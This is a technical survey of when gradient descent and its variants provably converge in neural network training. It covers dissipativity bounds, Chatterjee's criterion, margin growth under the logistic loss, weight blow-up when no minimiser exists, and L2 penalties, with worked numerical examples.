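The eigenvalue is zero only where certain determinants vanish. These determinants are analytic functions, so each is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random point almost surely avoids. One example with non-zero determinants is therefore enough to show that the eigenvalue is non-zero for almost all weights and data. Wang constructs such an example for networks whose last feedforward block has more than nd hidden units. The proof must also rule out GD reaching a zero eigenvalue at a later step. For all except finitely many step sizes, the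 set of points that one step sends into a set of measure zero also has measure zero. Applying this repeatedly shows that, from almost every starting point, GD never reaches weights where the eigenvalue is zero.

Combined with the descent lemma, this gives

L(wₖ) ≤ L(w₀) · ∏ₛ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ (1 − 2η(1 − ηβ/2) μ(wₛ)/n).

Every factor is below 1, but the product need not tend to zero. If the factors were 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, the loss would fall at every step but never get below half its initial value. The two-weight network's run from (1, −1) to the saddle at the origin is an example, because μ shrinks towards zero along the way without reaching it.

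Wang also proves that any stationary point outside the bad set is a global minimiser, because the gradient there is zero only when every error is zero. This does not guarantee that GD reaches a global minimiser, since the path can approach a stationary point inside the bad set from outside, as the run from (1, −1) does. That run starts on an exceptional line, but the theorem does not rule out the same outcome from ordinary starts in larger networks.

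### How dissipativity keeps the weights in a ball

The third ingredient limits how strongly GD can push the weights away from a reference point. Choose any stationary point w\*, which need not be where training ends. The loss is dissipative with constant ρ if

⟨∇L(w), w − w\*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖∇L(w)‖²

at every w in a ball around w\* where the gradient is longer than ε. If the left side is positive, a small step moves the weights closer to w\*. If it is negative, the step moves them away, and ρ limits how far. A loss that is convex on the ball has ρ = 0.

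The bound on the weights follows in a few lines. Expanding the square after one GD step and applying dissipativity gives

‖wₖ₊₁ − w\*‖² ≤ ‖wₖ − w\*‖² + η(2ρ + η)‖∇L(wₖ)‖².

The squared distance can therefore grow only in proportion to the squared gradients, and the descent lemma limits their sum. If η ≤ (2 − δ)/β for some δ between 0 and 2, each step lowers the loss by at least (δη/2)‖∇L‖². The loss cannot fall below zero, so the squared gradients add up to at most 2L(w₀)/(δη). The η in this sum cancels the η in front, and since Wang also requires η ≤ 1, the weights stay within distance

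R = √(‖w₀ − w\*‖² + max{(4ρ + 2)/δ, 0} · L(w₀))

of w\*. Because R does not involve the step size, one can fix the ball first, evaluate β on it and then choose η. A step-by-step argument like the one in the wide-network proofs then keeps the weights in the ball.

This protection ends when the gradient first falls to ε. The theorem says nothing about whether the weights stay bounded after that.

### What the theorem requires in numbers

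Every continuously differentiable loss that has a stationary point satisfies the dissipativity condition for some ρ. On a ball of radius r, ρ = r/ε always works, since the inner product is at least −r‖∇L‖ and the gradient is longer than ε. Wang presents this generality as evidence that the condition is mild, but using ρ = r/ε makes the radius R large. With an initial loss of 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, setting r = R in the formula gives R² = ‖w₀ − w\*‖² + 400R + 2, so R is about 400 even if training starts very close to w\*. This figure and the others below are calculations from the theorem, not results in the paper.

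A cruder argument gives a tighter bound and needs no reference point. While the gradient is longer than ε, its length is at most its squared length divided by ε, so the whole path is at most 2L(w₀)/(δε) long, which is 200 here. Dissipativity therefore helps only if ρ is well below its default.

In the two-weight network, with the origin as w\*, the smallest valid ρ is about √2/ε, or 141 instead of 40,000. For a start at about (1.55, 1.55), where the loss is 1, R drops to about 24, but GD with small steps travels only 0.78 from there, to (1, 1). A tighter tolerance still requires a larger ball, because the smallest valid ρ grows as 1/ε. Near the curve of minimisers, the inner product shrinks in proportion to the error, while the squared gradient shrinks in proportion to the square of the error.

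A larger ball requires a smaller step size η. For the two-weight network, the curvature on a ball of radius 400 around the origin can reach 240,000, which limits η to about 4 × 10⁻⁶. At that step size, the descent lemma guarantees a gradient below 0.01 only after about five billion steps. Wang's formula for β would require an even smaller step size, below 10⁻¹⁵ for this network, because it adds the largest gradient in the ball to the radius before evaluating S.

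Wang's reply is a corollary with more favourable scaling. Let r now stand for the bottleneck dimension, defined by taking the smaller side of each weight matrix and then the largest of these values. A layer with 500,000 units that reads and writes 10 numbers contributes only 10. Under a standard random initialization, R is of order √(rH) with high probability, and the permitted step is at least of order (1 + √(rH))^(−q) for some exponent q. Neither depends on the largest width. The corollary adds several assumptions:

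- The reference point w\* has a norm comparable to that of the initial weights.
- The loss stays below a constant, and the gradient grows at most polynomially, throughout a region of radius order √(rH).
- The tolerance ε is at least of order 1/√(rH).

The last of these explains part of the improvement. With r = 10 and ten layers, it permits tolerances of order 0.1 but not arbitrarily small ones. The corollary also does not specify q. If q were 4, the step in this example would be of order 10⁻⁴.

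Wang also proves a version that does not assume dissipativity, for runs whose total training time T (the step size times the number of steps) is fixed in advance. The weights move at most √(2T · L(w₀)/δ). With an initial loss of 1 and δ = 1, 10,000 steps of size 0.01 move them at most about 14, if 0.01 is an allowed step size on the ball of that radius. This bound is probably more useful for a run of known length.

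The required width is small compared with that in the wide-network proofs but large in practice. For 50,000 examples with d = 10, one layer needs more than 500,000 units, whereas a bound of order n⁴ requires about 6 × 10¹⁸ units in every layer. In *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, Nguyen and Mondelli (2020) proved convergence to a global minimum with only n units in the first hidden layer, followed by layers whose widths narrow and do not grow with n. For a common random initialization, however, their proof needs on the order of n² units in the first layer, or 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples.

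Wang's theorem applies to full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size. It does not cover SGD, Adam, weight decay or step-size schedules, which Wang leaves for future work. Most transformer training uses some combination of these.

### Chatterjee's criterion

A different test tells from the starting point alone whether GD will reach zero loss. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, a revision of work from 2022, considers a ball of radius r around the start. Let α be the smallest value of ‖∇L‖²/L in the ball, ignoring points where the loss is zero. If

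4L(w₀) < r²α,

then the ball contains a point of zero loss, and GD with a small enough step converges to it geometrically without leaving the ball.

In continuous time, √L falls by at least √α/2 for each unit of distance travelled. It starts at √L(w₀) and cannot become negative, so the path is at most 2√(L(w₀)/α) long. The inequality in the criterion requires this bound to be less than the radius r. The argument does not depend on width.

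Chatterjee applies the test to networks of any fixed width and depth with smooth, strictly increasing activations. The inputs must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. The initialization is unusual in that the first-layer weights and all biases are zero, the hidden-layer weights are positive, and the output weights are positive and large. Because the hidden-layer and output weights are positive, the contributions of different paths through the network never cancel. This and the independence of the inputs keep the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK above zero. The network's initial output is zero whatever the output weights are, so increasing them raises α without raising the initial loss, and the criterion is always satisfied when they are large enough.

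In the two-weight network, let a be the output weight and b the first-layer weight, and suppose GD starts at (a, b) = (A, 0). On a ball of radius r < A, the criterion becomes r(A − r) > 1, which r = A/2 satisfies whenever A > 2. From (3, 0), GD with small steps ends near (3.02, 0.33). The kernel a² + b² changes by only about 2%, so training is nearly lazy even though the network is narrow. Chatterjee describes the proof as "directly in this spirit", referring to results on lazy training.

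The requirement that training inputs be linearly independent is restrictive. A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so at most 3,072 such images can be linearly independent. Chatterjee says that the theorem gives no guarantee when examples greatly outnumber input dimensions, as they usually do in deep learning.

Under ordinary random initialization, the guarantee is much weaker. It applies only when every weight after the first layer falls between 2M and 3M, where M is at least 1 and can be much larger. The probability of this is positive, but Chatterjee warns that it can be very small. For a network with two hidden layers of five neurons and weights of the usual variance, the formula gives less than 10⁻¹⁶⁰, though this is only a lower bound on the chance of success. In Chatterjee's experiments with networks of this size on synthetic data, random starts did not consistently reach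 zero error in 4,000 steps, while the recommended start reduced the loss geometrically over several orders of magnitude.

The criterion has not yet led to a comparable theorem for SGD. *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent with applications to deep neural networks* (2024) derives a similar general condition that is sufficient for convergence, but does not show that a similarly wide class of deep networks satisfies it.

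Other researchers have changed the algorithm instead, so their results don't apply to ordinary GD. Akiyama (2025), in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima*, still assumes linearly independent inputs but trains one layer at a time. The method gives each hidden layer its own target values and adjusts these along with the weights. It follows from the convergence proof that the weights stay bounded, and Akiyama uses this to bound the error on new data. Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, study networks of fixed width trained with a Gauss–Newton method, which rescales the gradient using the network's Jacobian. They bound the total length of the path the weights take, so the weights stay in a bounded region.

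### Mean-field limits and very deep networks

Another way to let weights move is to divide the network's output by its width m instead of by √m. In the network f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼbⱼx, raising the output at x = 1 by 1 requires the products aⱼbⱼ to rise by 1 on average, so typical weights move by an amount of order 1 however wide the network is. Under the 1/√m scaling with m = 10,000, the typical weight moved by 0.005. As m grows, it becomes easier to follow the distribution of the neurons' weights than each neuron separately. In the limit, called the mean-field limit, training becomes a gradient flow on probability distributions.

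Most global convergence results of this kind concern shallow networks. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a model with infinitely many layers and infinitely many attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel) per layer. Depth becomes a continuous variable from 0 to 1, and each depth has its own distribution of heads. The model has only attention layers, and it keeps one of the usual attention matrices fixed and adds an extra bias to another.

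Barboni and colleagues prove that training in continuous time is well defined and, under two conditions, converges geometrically to a global minimiser. The first condition is that part of the NTK is positive at the start. They show that this depends on the inputs being sufficiently distinct, and that random samples of tokens (the vectors an attention layer processes) almost surely qualify. The second condition is that the initial loss is sufficiently small. The mean-field scaling allows weights to move far, but this second condition limits the convergence proof to runs that begin close to a solution.

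*Convergence and Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks* (Cont, Rossier and Xu, 2023) studies finite networks of constant width. Each of the H layers adds H^(−1/2)σ(Wₖh) to its input h. The proof tracks the size of the weights directly, through the sum of the squared layer norms, along with a measure of how much neighbouring layers differ. If both quantities are small enough at one step, the loss falls, and the fall in the loss keeps both small at the next step. Each layer's norm therefore stays below c/√H for a constant c, which bounds the norm of the whole network by c at any depth.

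The layers start with norms of order 1/H, so they can grow by a factor of order √H, or about 10 in a network with 100 layers. The bound is not derived from the weights staying close to their initial values. The theorem requires a depth of order 1/ε and on the order of log(1/ε) steps to bring the loss below ε.

The guarantee again needs strong assumptions. The inputs must be nearly orthogonal to one another, and the initial loss can be at most about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸/(n²d), even with the most favourable choice of constants. For ten examples in ten dimensions, this limit is 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, although every target has length 1. A deep network with such small initial weights returns its input almost unchanged, so the targets must nearly equal the inputs. Cont and colleagues say that their analysis extends with minimal changes to networks with extra linear layers at both ends, which could relax this requirement.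 They say they prove only local convergence because local minima are guaranteed to exist in their general setting.

### Why SGD and Adam can still miss the global minimum

Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence proof for stochastic gradient descent*, show that when SGD trains a ReLU network of any depth to learn a constant function, the expected loss tends to zero if the step sizes are small enough but have an infinite sum. Jentzen's group has also proved that SGD and Adam can fail, with high probability, to reach a global minimiser.

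Dead neurons are a simple way for this to happen. If wx + b is negative for every input x in the data, a ReLU neuron with weight w and bias b always outputs zero, and the gradients of its incoming and outgoing weights are zero too, so SGD and Adam never change the neuron. When inputs are between 0 and 1 and w and b are standard normal, a neuron is dead at the start with probability 3/8. In a layer of ten such neurons, at least one is dead with probability 1 − (5/8)¹⁰, or about 99%, and this probability rises with width.

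A dead neuron prevents a network from reaching a global minimum only if the lowest loss requires every neuron. Suppose the target is x² and the loss is averaged over all inputs between 0 and 1. No finite ReLU network fits this curve exactly, and each additional neuron lowers the best achievable loss, so a network with a dead neuron cannot reach its minimum loss. If the target is constant, dead neurons don't prevent a global minimum, because the output bias can fit the data alone. They also don't prevent it in the very wide ReLU networks for which Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved convergence. Those networks contain many dead neurons, but the remaining ones are more than enough to fit a finite set of examples.

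The assumptions of the other convergence theorems rule out this failure. Wang and Chatterjee both require smooth activations, and Chatterjee's must also be strictly increasing, so that no neuron has zero slope. Chatterjee also chooses the starting weights, while Cont et al. and Barboni et al. assume that training starts close to a solution. Wang allows almost any starting weights but proves only that the gradient becomes small, which can also happen near a poor local minimum.

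Smooth activations do not remove the practical problem. At an input of −6, the slope of GELU is about −4 × 10⁻⁸. A neuron with that input is not dead, and Wang's μ can remain positive, but the neuron learns so slowly that it may be no more useful than a dead one within any realistic run.

A network can also miss the global minimum and still have a low loss. The best fit to x² by k straight pieces has a mean squared error of 1/(180k⁴), so going from ten pieces to six raises the error seven or eight times, but only from about 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁶.

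## Training problems in which the weights grow without limit

The proofs described so far show that the path of gradient descent stays in a ball, or at least does so until the gradient falls below a tolerance. In some training problems no ball contains the whole path, because the loss approaches its infimum only as the weights go to infinity. One cause is the loss function, as in classification with the logistic loss. Another is a target function that the architecture can approximate arbitrarily closely but cannot represent exactly.

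### One weight and the logistic loss

Take the model f(x) = wx and a single example with input 1 and label +1. The logistic loss is L(w) = log(1 + e^(−w)), whose slope, −1/(1 + e^w), is never zero. Under gradient flow, the continuous-time limit of GD with very small steps, w obeys dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w). Starting from w = 0, the solution satisfies

w + e^w = t + 1.

For large t the exponential dominates, so w grows like log t and the loss falls like 1/t. At t = 1,000 the weight is about 6.9. GD with step size 0.1 takes ten million steps to reach t = 1,000,000, where the weight is still only about 13.8 and the loss is about 10⁻⁶.

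The descent lemma still holds when the weights grow in this way. The curvature never exceeds 1/4, so any step size below 8 lowers the loss at every w. But the PL constant shrinks like e^(−w)/2 as w grows, so the loss does not fall geometrically.

Whether the weights diverge also depends on the data. Suppose there are four examples with input 1, three labelled +1 and one labelled −1. The loss then has a minimum at w = log 3, about 1.1. With several input dimensions, the weights of a linear classifier diverge if some hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how the norm then keeps growing while the direction of the weights slowly turns towards the maximum-margin separator, the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest examples.

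### Deep networks that fit their labels

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this analysis to deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order M if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^M. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, and its order is the number of layers. Doubling all the weights of such a network with three layers multiplies every output by eight but doesn't change how it classifies any example. Once the network classifies every example correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the logistic loss, so no finite weights can minimise it.

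Their theorem begins at a moment when the loss, summed over the examples, is below log 2, which guarantees that every classification is correct. From then on gradient flow drives the loss to zero and the norm to infinity, whatever the width of the network. Up to constant factors, the rates are

‖w‖ ~ (log t)^(1/M) and L ~ 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/M)).

The growth of the norm is easiest to see with the exponential loss. Write qᵢ = yᵢf(xᵢ; w), which is positive when the network classifies example i correctly. Homogeneity implies ⟨∇qᵢ, w⟩ = Mqᵢ, and so

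½ d‖w‖²/dt = M Σᵢ qᵢe^(−qᵢ).

When every qᵢ is positive, the right side is positive and the norm must increase.

Lyu and Li compare weights of different lengths using the normalised margin, which is the smallest qᵢ divided by ‖w‖^M. They prove that a smoothed version of this margin never decreases, and that the difference between the smoothed and exact margins shrinks to zero as the norm grows. The two-weight network f(x) = abx, trained on the single example x = 1 with label +1, illustrates this. Under gradient flow, a² − b² stays constant while ab grows, so a and b become nearly equal and the normalised margin, ab/(a² + b²), rises towards its maximum of ½.

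| Time t | (a, b) | Norm | Loss | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 0.31 | 0.235 |
| about 1,200 | (3.47, 2.88) | 4.51 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.491 |
| about 13 million | (4.69, 4.27) | 6.34 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.498 |

The margin need not reach its global maximum. Lyu and Li prove that any direction the weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimising ‖w‖² subject to qᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. These conditions are the constrained counterpart of a zero gradient. They guarantee the largest margin for linear classifiers but not for deep networks.

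The difference appears even in a network with two ReLU neurons and no biases. The inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1. Both output weights start at 1, and the neurons' input weights start at (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1). Each neuron responds to only one input, and this never changes because the weights of −0.1 never receive a gradient. The normalised margin tends to 0.25, whereas a single neuron responding to both inputs would achieve about 0.354. Nearby starting points lead to the same result.

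Lyu and Li's theorem does not establish that the direction of the weights converges. They constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction keeps circling forever under gradient flow. If that happened in a real network, its predictions could keep changing however long it trained. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) rules this out for networks definable in an o-minimal structure, a technical condition that excludes endless oscillation and that standard layers satisfy. It proves that the curve traced by w/‖w‖ has finite length, so the direction converges, and so does the normalised margin of every example. In deep networks with no activation function, the linear classifier that the network computes converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier.

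These results apply only to certain algorithms. Ji and Telgarsky treat only gradient flow. Lyu and Li also treat GD, with a small constant step or one that increases as the loss falls, but their GD result requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) extends the KKT result to SGD on non-smooth networks. It allows a constant step size because the effective step, which governs the direction, shrinks without being adjusted.

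With other optimisers, the weights can grow in other directions. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the margin relative to a general norm instead of only the Euclidean one. According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), the direction under Adam also depends on the learning-rate schedule, though part of that analysis requires assuming that the gradients converge in direction.

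Homogeneity is a strong requirement, since biases and skip connections break it. A skip connection turns the two-weight network into abx + bx, and doubling the weights multiplies the first term by four but the second by only two. But when the weights are large, the first term dominates. Cai, Zhou and colleagues use this in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) to recover the main conclusions for nearly homogeneous networks: the norm grows like (log t)^(1/M), the direction converges, and for sufficiently smooth networks the limit satisfies the KKT conditions for the dominant part.

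The loss must first be small enough to outweigh the departure from homogeneity. For twice-differentiable networks, Cai and colleagues prove the same for GD with any constant step size η, provided the loss has already fallen to order 1/η or below. Their theorems cover residual connections, biases and GELU, but not normalisation layers or softmax attention, so they exclude standard transformers.

### When no best network exists

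With squared error, scaling up the weights of a network that fits its data usually makes the fit worse. The weights can still diverge, because the set of functions that a fixed architecture can compute is usually not closed, meaning that some sequences of functions in the set converge to a function outside it. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) identified this cause in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*.

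Two tanh neurons can compute

gₙ(x) = n(tanh(x + 1/n) − tanh(x)),

where n is now any positive number, not the number of examples. As n grows, gₙ approaches the derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh²(x). By Taylor's theorem the error is at most 1/(2n) times the largest second derivative of tanh, which is about 0.77, so it is at most about 0.385/n. An error of 0.001 requires n near 385 in this formula, with outer weights of 385 and −385 whose contributions almost cancel.

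No network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons computes the limit exactly, however wide it is. Extended to complex x, tanh blows up like 1/z at certain points, where z is the distance from the point, and a finite sum of tanh neurons blows up no faster than that. The derivative of tanh blows up faster, like 1/z².

Petersen and colleagues prove that, when distance is measured by mean squared error, the set of functions a network of fixed size can represent is not closed for any commonly used activation. When distance is measured by the largest error, they prove the same for all of these activations except ReLU and its close variants. With this second measure, the set is closed for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and Petersen and colleagues conjecture that it is also closed for deeper ReLU networks.

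The set of functions a network can compute becomes closed when the weights are restricted to a closed ball. The ball is compact and the function depends continuously on the weights, so the set of functions is also compact and contains a best approximation to any target. The same argument shows that if a target has no best approximation when the weights are unrestricted, the weights must grow without limit in any sequence of networks whose error approaches the lowest possible value. If they stayed in some ball, a subsequence would converge to a network that attains that error, which is a contradiction.

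A training problem can lack a minimiser even with finitely many data points. Consider one logistic neuron with an output weight and bias, and the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with targets 0, 1 and 1. Making the curve steeper brings the squared error arbitrarily close to zero, but the error never reaches zero. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so the outputs at 1 and 2 are equal only if the network is constant, and a constant network cannot fit both 0 and 1. A single ReLU neuron fits the same data exactly, with 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

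The width of a network can also determine whether a minimiser exists. Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, study one hidden layer with the activation x^d and a non-constant straight line as the target. A minimiser exists exactly when there are at least d hidden neurons. With fewer, the loss can still approach zero, but only as the weights diverge. For d = 2 and the target x, two neurons give an exact fit, ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²)/4. One neuron can only approximate x by x + εx², which it computes as ε(x + 1/(2ε))² − 1/(4ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, the approximation improves but the output bias grows in magnitude without limit, and at ε = 0.001 it is already −250.

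### Blow-up under gradient descent

When the loss has no minimiser, the weights are guaranteed to diverge only if training brings the loss towards its infimum. Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022), in *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods*, proved that this happens when a ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer and at least two hidden neurons is trained to fit a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle of an interval. Two neurons can form a ramp of slope s across the jump, and on an interval of length 1 the ramp's mean squared error is 1/(12s). This error approaches zero as s grows, so the infimum is zero, but the network cannot attain it because its output is continuous.

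The proof uses the facts that every stationary point has a loss of at least some ε > 0 and that a gradient flow that does not diverge converges to a stationary point. The loss never increases along the flow, so a flow that starts with a loss below ε cannot converge to a stationary point, and its weights must go to infinity.

Gallon and colleagues prove that, for tanh, logistic, softplus and several other activations, there is a polynomial target for which the weights diverge under both GD and gradient flow if the loss approaches its infimum. They do not prove that GD makes the loss approach its infimum. ReLU networks with one hidden layer, by contrast, have a minimiser for every Lipschitz target, meaning one whose slope is bounded.

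Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, removed the condition for gradient flow and extended the result to deep networks. They consider analytic activations such as tanh and GELU, and any polynomial target of degree at least two. If the network and the dataset are large enough, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no weights make it exactly zero. For the target x², one hidden layer of two neurons is large enough. In such cases, once gradient flow brings the loss below a certain threshold, the loss tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. The theorem does not give the value of the threshold.

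The result of Kranz and colleagues does not contradict the convergence theorems for very wide networks. Those theorems assume a network wide enough to fit a given dataset exactly, whereas Kranz and colleagues assume more data than a given network can fit exactly. Adding an L2 penalty would also restore a minimiser, but it would change the objective.

### What can converge instead

The weights do not converge in these problems, so a theorem cannot guarantee that they will. The most general replacement is a guarantee that the loss converges. Kranz and colleagues prove that, for gradient flow on networks with continuously differentiable activations and most common losses, either the weights converge to a stationary point or their norm goes to infinity while the loss still converges. If the loss ever comes close enough to its infimum, it converges to the infimum in both cases.

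Convergence of the direction is more informative for classification with homogeneous networks, because the direction alone determines every predicted label. In regression, it can be useless. As n grows in the tanh example, the direction of the weights tends to (1, −1)/√2 on the two outer weights and zero on all the others. A network with exactly those weights outputs zero for every input. The small differences between the neurons, which contain the information about the target, are lost in the limit. It is still not known whether the direction converges at all in the setting of Kranz and colleagues.

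### Slow growth over a finite run

Logarithmic growth adds little to the size of the weights in any run that a computer could finish. In the one-weight problem, w is still below 28 at t = 10¹². The weights of deeper networks grow even more slowly. Cai and colleagues classify ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, as nearly homogeneous of order 50 without its batch normalisation. If the norm of its weights followed (log t)^(1/50) exactly, it would grow by 1.4% between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000.

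A theorem that assumes bounded weights could therefore cover such a run, but the convergence rate it guarantees might be too slow to be useful. On the interval from −28 to 28, the PL constant of the one-weight problem is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³. With a step size of 1, the classical theorem guarantees only that the loss halves every two trillion steps.

The weights also take a long time to approach their limiting direction. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using SGD with a constant step size. After 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), the normalised margin had reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. A practical run with a constant step size may therefore stop long before the asymptotic theorems describe it well.

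When no minimiser exists, the weights can grow faster and the growth can be more harmful. Near the tanh weights with n = 385, the largest curvature of half the mean squared error on the interval from −1 to 1 is about 180,000, which limits the classical step size to about 10⁻⁵. The curvature depends on the path the weights take. The symmetric formula (n/2)(tanh(x + 1/n) − tanh(x − 1/n)) has an error of at most 1/(3n²), so it reaches an error of 0.001 with outer weights near 9 and a curvature of about 100. Gradient flow confined to this formula would increase the outer weights roughly like t^(1/6), which is slow but eventually faster than any power of log t.

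In either case, the curvature grows as the square of the outer weights, so any fixed step size eventually exceeds the classical limit. Kranz and colleagues observed growing norms in experiments with SGD and Adam, but their divergence theorem covers only gradient flow. They say the main obstacle to extending it to GD and SGD is the lack of control over the Hessian.

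## Adding a penalty on weight size to the loss

An L2 penalty prevents the unlimited growth of the weights. GD then minimises

F(w) = L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

for some constant λ > 0. If L is continuous and never negative, F has a minimiser even when L has none, because far from the origin the penalty alone exceeds any given value of F. However, a minimiser of F usually isn't a minimiser of L.

### How the penalty bounds the weights

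Suppose that L is never negative and that every GD step lowers F. Then

(λ/2)‖wₜ‖² ≤ F(wₜ) ≤ F(w₀) = L(w₀) + (λ/2)‖w₀‖²,

and therefore

‖wₜ‖² ≤ ‖w₀‖² + 2L(w₀)/λ.

With an initial loss of 1 and λ = 0.0001, the bound on the norm is at least 141, wherever training starts. The weights may stay far below this bound. In the one-weight logistic problem, w grows forever without a penalty. With λ = 0.0001 and a start at 0, the bound is 118, but GD with small steps converges to the minimiser of F at about 7.2.

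The step size must suit the region the weights visit, and the bound on that region assumes that F falls. The argument avoids circularity because the radius R, the square root of the right-hand side above, doesn't depend on the step size. One can fix the ball of radius R first, find the largest curvature β of F inside it, and choose any η below 2/β. Suppose a GD step then left the ball. The descent lemma would still apply at the point where the step crossed the boundary, so F would be below F(w₀) there. But the penalty alone equals (λ/2)R² = F(w₀) on the boundary, which is a contradiction.

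A weaker penalty gives a larger ball, and so a smaller permitted step. Take the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² and a start near (1.55, 1.55), where the loss is 1. With λ = 0.1, the largest curvature in the ball is about 38, and η must be below 0.05. With λ = 0.0001, the curvature can reach 30,000 and the limit falls to 0.00007, although GD with small steps travels a distance of less than 1 in both cases. The effect is stronger in deeper networks. For a chain of H scalar weights, the largest curvature grows like R^(2H−2), or roughly λ^(−(H−1)), so with ten layers, dividing λ by 10 can divide the permitted step by a billion.

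GD on F then approaches stationary points of F. If L is analytic, the weights converge to a single point by the theorem of Absil and colleagues, which applies because the penalty keeps the iterates bounded. At that point, the gradient of L is −λw, and its length is at most λR. For an initial loss of 1, λ = 0.0001 and a start near the origin, this bound is about 0.014. The limit is therefore nearly stationary for L too, but it may be near a saddle or a poor local minimum.

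The penalty can also create poor local minima. For the network abcx, with weights a, b and c, the origin is a flat stationary point of the original loss L, and any λ > 0 makes it a local minimum of the penalized loss F. If the three weights start equal and smaller than about λ, gradient descent shrinks them to zero.

### When a penalty leads to zero training loss

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks*, give conditions under which GD on F comes close to a global minimiser of L. Their paper appeared in September, three months after Yuqing Wang's theorem for general architectures, and it covers the same residual networks with squared error. It keeps the earlier technical conditions and adds these:

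- Zero weights are a stationary point of L.
- L is dissipative around zero with constant ρ wherever its gradient is longer than ε, and λ is below 1/(2ρ).
- Weights with zero loss form a wall between the starting point and a ball around the origin, whose radius is slightly more than 2ε/λ.

Their proof also fixes a ball before choosing the step size. Outside the small ball around the origin, the squared gradient of F is at least a constant multiple of F, so F falls geometrically. Since F is at least (λ/2)‖w‖², the weights must eventually move inward. The steps are too short to jump over the wall. When gradient descent reaches the wall, L is of order η² and its gradient is of order η.

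Wang's earlier theorem, for GD without a penalty, guarantees only a small gradient. The new result is stronger because it concerns the loss itself. But it depends on the wall, which is a severe requirement, as a few calculations from the stated assumptions show.

Dividing a space of P weights takes a set of P − 1 dimensions, just as dividing a room takes a surface rather than a curve. Fitting n examples with d outputs each imposes nd equations, so the zero-loss set typically has P − nd dimensions. It can therefore divide the space only if nd = 1, which means one example with one output.

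The two-weight network is such a case, and its curves ab = 1 divide the plane. But with ε = 0.01, the smallest valid ρ is about 141, so λ must be below 0.0035 and the small ball has a radius of at least 5.7. The curves come within 1.41 of the origin, so they cut through this ball instead of shielding it. Reducing ε doesn't help, because ρ grows as 1/ε.

The condition at zero also excludes some common designs. If a skip connection turns the two-weight network into abx + bx, the derivative of the loss with respect to b at the origin is −1 for the example x = 1 with target 1. A residual network with a linear final layer also fails the condition unless the products of inputs and targets sum to zero over the data. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin assume such a final layer in the part of their paper on new data.

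Even when every condition holds, GD cannot stay near the wall indefinitely. The theorem allows for this, but its inequality rules it out for any ε > 0. The inequality makes F fall geometrically while GD remains there, but the weights' norm is at least 2ε/λ, which keeps F above 2ε²/λ. The theorem therefore identifies a way for shrinking weights to potentially pass through a global minimum, under conditions that almost no realistic training problem meets.

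### Stochastic gradient descent with a penalty

An SGD step can raise F, so the bound for GD does not carry over. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, obtain one for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by H matrices with no activation in between. Their paper, dated October 2026, uses squared error and the penalty

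λ(½‖w‖²)^p, with p ≥ H.

The theorem assumes at least two layers, which excludes the ordinary L2 penalty, the case p = 1. The exponent matters because the gradient of the loss on a few examples can grow like ‖w‖^(2H−1), while the gradient of the penalty grows like ‖w‖^(2p−1). If p > H, the penalty gradient is larger than the loss gradient far from the origin, whichever way the loss gradient points. If p = H, the two can grow equally fast, so λ must also be large. For ten layers, inputs of length 1 and one example per step, λ must exceed about 162.

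The step sizes are

ηₖ = bₖ / (pλ(½r²)^(p−1)),

where r is the radius of the ball that the theorem guarantees, and the numbers bₖ lie between 0 and 1. An adaptive version replaces r by the current weight norm and caps the result. Either choice prevents the penalty's pull from carrying the weights past the origin. If the bₖ have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as 1/(k + 1) does, then with probability 1 the penalised loss converges, its gradient tends to zero, and the weights approach the set of stationary points. The proof compares SGD with gradient flow. As the steps shrink, the noise averages out, and SGD follows the flow ever more closely over any fixed stretch of time. The theorem doesn't guarantee a global minimum or convergence to a single point.

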